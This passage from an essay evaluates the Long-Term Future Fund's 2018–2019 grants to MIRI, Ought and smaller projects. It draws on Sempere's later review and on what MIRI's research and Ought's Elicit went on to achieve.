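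Some evidence suggests that such grants could change what people did. Ozzie Gooen, who was building the forecasting community, received $20,000 in November and told the fund a few months later that the money had given him the security to be more ambitious. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, also applied in November but did not receive his $39,000 grant until April. By then Habryka preferred a different plan from the one in Miles's first application, so the wait may have improved the grant.

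The committee had no time to check more projects in November, so its realistic alternative to funding MIRI and Ought was to keep the $50,000 for the next round. That would probably have been better if money had remained scarce. But the unexpected $715,000 arrived before then, so an extra $50,000 would have made little difference.

The same thing happened in April on a larger scale. The roughly $300,000 left unspent was more than MIRI, Ought and CFAR received together, so their grants did not directly take money from small projects. Habryka's caution about some applicants limited their funding more. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked for $150,000, but he recommended only $70,000 because it had no full-time leader and he was not confident enough to fund the rest.

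The committee could also have given the spare money to established organisations, which needed less checking. If it had given them the 60% share it considered in November, they would have received about $525,000 in April, more than twice what they got. It apparently preferred to save the money, which was a good sign for the small projects.

### Reasons to give anyway

The best argument for any of these grants is that Ought wanted more funders. A new donor may give little at first but already know the organisation when it urgently needs help. Open Philanthropy also sometimes limited its support to half of what a charity needed, and some charities argued that this made each dollar from other donors worth two. It does not seem to have limited its support for Ought in this way, since it gave about two thirds of the donations Ought announced in February 2020. The fund could have offered Ought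 a relationship with a second institution, but its independence from Open Philanthropy was limited while Beckstead, who worked there, was advising the committee.

The fund's other early reason for supporting Ought was to set an example. That reason was much weaker by April, when the fund published 18 grants to individuals and projects, with explanations. Anyone planning to apply could learn more from those than from another grant to Ought.

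Publishing the reasoning behind a grant may also influence other donors. One commenter found the April report more informative than a typical report from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Habryka's case for MIRI could have affected far more than $50,000 in donations if it persuaded people to give or to stop giving. He could have published the same case without a grant, although readers may take a recommendation more seriously when it comes with one.

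Some donors also prefer to give to the team they trust most and let it decide how to use the money. This is a good reason to make a grant unrestricted, since MIRI's staff knew more about their work than the committee did. But trust in the staff is not evidence that they needed this particular grant.

### Later grants, and the fund's successor

The committee gave MIRI $100,000 in April 2020, twice as much as the year before. This was less than 2% of the $6,243,750 that MIRI had received two months earlier on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020).

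In her explanation in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Helen Toner admitted that MIRI was hard to evaluate because its work did not fit an existing discipline, depended on guesses about future AI and had become largely private. But she saw enough evidence of good work in the team's record, some recent hires and, above all, *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of a paper on decision theory.

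When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) posted the report on the forum that September, a commenter objected that many doctoral students publish more than one paper in a couple of years. Others replied that the journal was one of the best in philosophy and accepted only about 5% of submissions. The paper is good evidence that some of MIRI's public work met a high academic standard. It is weak evidence about MIRI as a whole, which spent $6 million in 2019, and no evidence about its private research.

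Toner also did not explain why MIRI needed more money, a question that had confused Habryka a year earlier. Wage did explain this for two other organisations in the same round. 80,000 Hours had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of likely donors, so it received $100,000. Rethink Priorities, a research group, received $68,200 for work on nuclear weapons and AI arms control that it probably could not expand without the grant. The three organisations received about half the money in the round.

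Habryka wrote in the same report that he was spending less time on the fund because he had become less excited about the value it could add. He did not yet explain why his view had changed, so it may have had nothing to do with MIRI.

The fund closed in August 2026. In announcing the closure, EA Funds explained that few others had made AI safety grants in 2017, but that several funders had large programmes by 2026. The fund's managers also had other work that they considered more useful, and some of the grants they liked best had created legal difficulties or risks to CEA's reputation. The closure was not a judgement on the early grants to MIRI and Ought. The managers planned to spend about three quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, on existing applicants and similar projects, and to give the rest to a new fund.

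EA Funds expects the new Transformative AI Fund to make mostly grants below $150,000 to early-stage projects, and does not think the fund's comparative advantage is in supporting established organisations that large funders already serve well. It also warns that donors giving alone tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is "disproportionately what least needs a marginal dollar". The 2018 committee had the same problem when it ran out of time to check the smaller applications. Established organisations can still apply to the new fund, but only for money to start a new project.

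## What later evaluations and the recipients' records show

### Sempere's review

In June 2021, about two years after the second round, Sempere reviewed the grants from both rounds. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done so. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had received $90,000 in the two rounds. Sempere tried to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient, mostly without consulting anyone. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

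| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere called this a 30 to 40% success rate and found it intuitively disappointing, but the table shows a higher rate. Eleven of the 23 grants did as well as expected or better, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Including the five grants left unrated because of a conflict of interest lowers these figures to 39% and 33%, within Sempere's range, but wrongly counts those five as failures. If the six grants that Sempere could find little about are excluded from the 23, the success rate is 65%.

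When a commenter asked what "expected" meant, Sempere replied that he had judged each of those 17 grants on its own terms, by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's explanation or something similarly valuable. The expectations were therefore not forecasts by the fund, although another commenter took it as a sign of good prediction by the fund that about as many grants had beaten expectations as had fallen short.

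This standard works badly for an unrestricted donation, though it works well for a conference, which either happens or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues had tied MIRI's first grant to particular research, but the second had no purpose beyond supporting MIRI. The fund made Ought's first grant partly to set an example for donors, which it did on the day the report came out.

Sempere's published review gives no rating for MIRI or Ought. The rated and unrated grants add up to exactly what the fund paid in both rounds plus the $28,000 for novels, so the MIRI and Ought grants were almost certainly in the sample. Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private because a bad rating might hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and might also be wrong. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them at least somewhat useful.

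The closest thing to a public rating is Sempere's reply in the comments that individuals had done better than organisations, but that there weren't many organisations. The fund had categorised only MIRI, Ought and CFAR as organisations. CFAR's $150,000 grant is too large for any class except "very little information", so Sempere either found little about it or left it out. If he used the fund's categories, his comparison is based on at most four grants to two organisations.

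The ratings also don't measure how much good a grant did. As another commenter pointed out, the table would look the same if one grant had produced 99% of the benefit. This matters for MIRI in particular, because Habryka's argument for giving it more money relied on a few organisations being many times better than the rest.

Sempere published two of his individual assessments, and both show that a grant's effects are easier to trace at a small project than at MIRI, which could not have linked a similar result to $50,000. Robert Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the fund's $39,000 grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, and its organiser said the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent.

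### How the fund followed up its grants

Habryka, Toner and Wage appear to have made no later public statement about what MIRI or Ought achieved with the grants from these two rounds. The managers had a good opportunity in December 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund spent four days answering questions on the forum. Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, said that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" and that some of the critics had been right. He would not name the grants, to avoid harming the recipients. The critics had mostly objected to grants to individuals, so he probably did not mean the grants to MIRI or Ought.

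According to the same discussion, there was little to report because the managers evaluated past work in detail only when a recipient applied for more money. Many grants were too small to justify the time a detailed evaluation would take, though CEA did require recipients to say how they had spent their money. The managers also made no formal forecasts of what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried making such forecasts for his own work at LessWrong and found that a useful set took him at least five to ten hours.

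Habryka did follow up on some small projects. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report, he wrote that the forecasting website Metaculus had found the full-time leader it lacked in 2019, and that he was happy with its progress. In the same report, Toner recommended MIRI's third grant without mentioning the first two or the research the first was for. MIRI had said only four months earlier that the concrete results of that research were disappointing, which a donor deciding whether to give again would have wanted to know.

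Habryka told the questioners that the fund could not properly evaluate organisations year after year. He thought its methods suited small projects and also established organisations that someone else was already evaluating. Ought's main evaluator was Open Philanthropy, which had planned a yearly call with Ought's founder and a review of its papers, code and other published results. Relying on a larger funder saves work, but the smaller fund is then unlikely to notice a mistake that the larger one has missed.

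One manager also estimated that organisations that were not short of money could probably achieve 10 to 20% more if they invested twice as much in their staff. If staff account for most of the budget, the extra dollars would do only a tenth to a fifth as much good as the average dollar already spent. The estimate is rough, because it was a quick answer to a question about how to give away $1 billion, but it supports Habryka's decision to limit MIRI's grant.

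By then the fund had largely moved away from such grants. In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund told donors it would keep focusing on individuals and small projects, where it thought it had an advantage over larger funders. All but one of the grants in its next round went to individuals. Habryka said much more of the money would go to established organisations if Open Philanthropy and another large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not exist. A later manager's retrospective, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, credits the fund with supporting individuals, smaller projects and new organisations.

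Habryka wrote his colleagues a long explanation of why he had become less excited about the fund, but circumstances changed faster than he could edit it, and he never published it in full. He did say that he had become less involved partly because the fund was under pressure to make safer grants, which he thought had greatly reduced its expected value.

### What success or failure can show

Risky research usually fails, even when it was worth trying. Suppose a research programme is equally likely to be a good bet, with a 10% chance of success, or a bad one, with a 1% chance. Failure would lower the probability that it was a good bet only from 50% to about 48%, while success would raise it to about 91%. A failure is therefore weak evidence of whether a donor chose well, unless the way the programme failed provides more evidence.

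A success would be much better evidence that the organisation deserved support, but it would not show that a small grant had helped. Even if MIRI had solved alignment in 2020, it would have had the same staff and ideas without the fund's $50,000.

Better evidence on that question is whether the organisation later had to delay hiring somebody or give up a project because it couldn't pay.

### MIRI after 2018

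In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), published that December, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirms that this was the research from the 2018 update, which the fund had cited as the reason for its first grant.

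Soares was not sure why the work had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. The reason matters to donors because a better-informed funder might have spotted a wrong theory in 2018, whereas a good idea carried out badly may be worth someone else trying again. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders could not find out which explanation was right.

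Lack of money was not among the explanations. Soares said progress had been too slow, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. More researchers might have sped it up, but by the end of 2019 MIRI had already added eight of the ten research staff it wanted, and a ninth was about to start. In 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, above its estimate of $6.8 million, largely because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. It then held no formal winter fundraiser, partly because donors had already given so much and partly because its plans were unsettled. This suggests that the fund's money made almost no difference to whether the research succeeded.

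MIRI's older mathematical work, which included the logical induction result that had impressed Habryka, was separate from the project that failed, and it continued on a smaller scale. MIRI considered two theories its most interesting public work of 2020, and both address problems of embedded agency. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let the boundary between an agent and its surroundings vary with how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities under consideration. An unrestricted grant supported this work as well as the failed project, so it would be unfair to count only the failure.

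The episode also partly tests Habryka's argument about integrity. He had trusted MIRI's staff to do the right thing even where he could not check. They then told donors that their main project had failed, although few people outside MIRI could have discovered this. That is good evidence that they were honest, but it doesn't show that they were good at choosing research, which donors who could not see the research also needed them to be.

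According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and supporting its earlier research on a smaller scale. It said policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on. By 2024, it had long since spent the fund's early grants. Habryka had hoped the people he trusted there would create theory, but they had decided they could do more good through public argument.

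### Ought and Elicit

Ought's record is easier to follow because it published its results. In its December 2018 update, Ought thanked the fund for the first grant and reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments over six months. By October 2019, it had more than 60 participants working a combined total of over 150 hours a week. It had also hired a machine-learning engineer and finally filled the chief operating officer role. Hiring was therefore probably less of an obstacle when Ought was spending the second grant, so the larger sum may have been more useful than Wage's explanation suggested.

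Ought had also changed its experiments, from asking people to produce an answer in small pieces to asking them to check an expert's work in small pieces. In one experiment, its staff wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, and each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. For example, an argument might say that a critic enjoyed a film because the critic "checked the time every five minutes". A person who sees only that step can tell that something is wrong. If people can reliably catch bad steps like this, they could supervise a machine whose whole argument is too long for anyone to check.

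The method caught some of the bad arguments, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though no argument had more than five steps. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form" and thought better guidelines and more varied evidence would improve it. The result was modest after more than a year of work, but it answered part of the question Ought had set out to study, and other researchers could learn from it. Ought also tried using language models to split up questions automatically, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions.

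Language models soon became good enough to build a product on, and Ought made Elicit, a research assistant that helps people find and review scientific papers. In Ought's *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session, its staff described Elicit as a form of factored cognition because they supervised the steps of its reasoning rather than judging only its final answers. By then, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. The staff had struggled to choose good tasks for their early experiments, and Elicit's users gave them tasks and quicker feedback.

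In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and had raised $9 million. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake. Ought expected to do very little itself for the next few years, but said it might resume work if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

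Most of what donors to the charity had funded now belonged to a company, which could have been a bad deal for them if the company had paid too little. Ought said that three directors, including Paul Christiano, had made the decision with legal advice and an independent valuation, and that none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company. If the company does well, Ought's share in it could pay for more charitable work than the original donations did.

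The fund's description of Ought as putting alignment ideas into real-world applications was premature in 2018 but fitted Elicit well by 2022. It is much less clear whether Elicit makes advanced AI safer. Many people can find a research assistant useful even if its methods don't help them supervise a system that is trying to deceive them. Given how much Ought raised from other donors, it would very probably have reached the same point without the fund.

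### AI Impacts

AI Impacts became known in 2017 for its survey of machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy later gave the group $345,000 for an expert survey on progress in AI, more than three times the group's total spending in 2018. Open Philanthropy evidently thought the researchers' forecasts were worth collecting again, despite Grace's warning that they were weak evidence.

Open Philanthropy's general support for AI Impacts also grew. Its first three grants, in 2016, 2018 and 2020, totaled $182,000. It then gave $364,893 and, in 2023, another $620,000. Most of this money came after the fund's grant in September 2020, although Open Philanthropy might have given more earlier if AI Impacts had run short of money.

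AI Impacts' donation page from about 2023 lists CEA among its past supporters, probably because CEA legally made the fund's grant. AI Impacts did not yet have enough money to last through that year, and said it would use more funding to hire researchers and run a summer internship.
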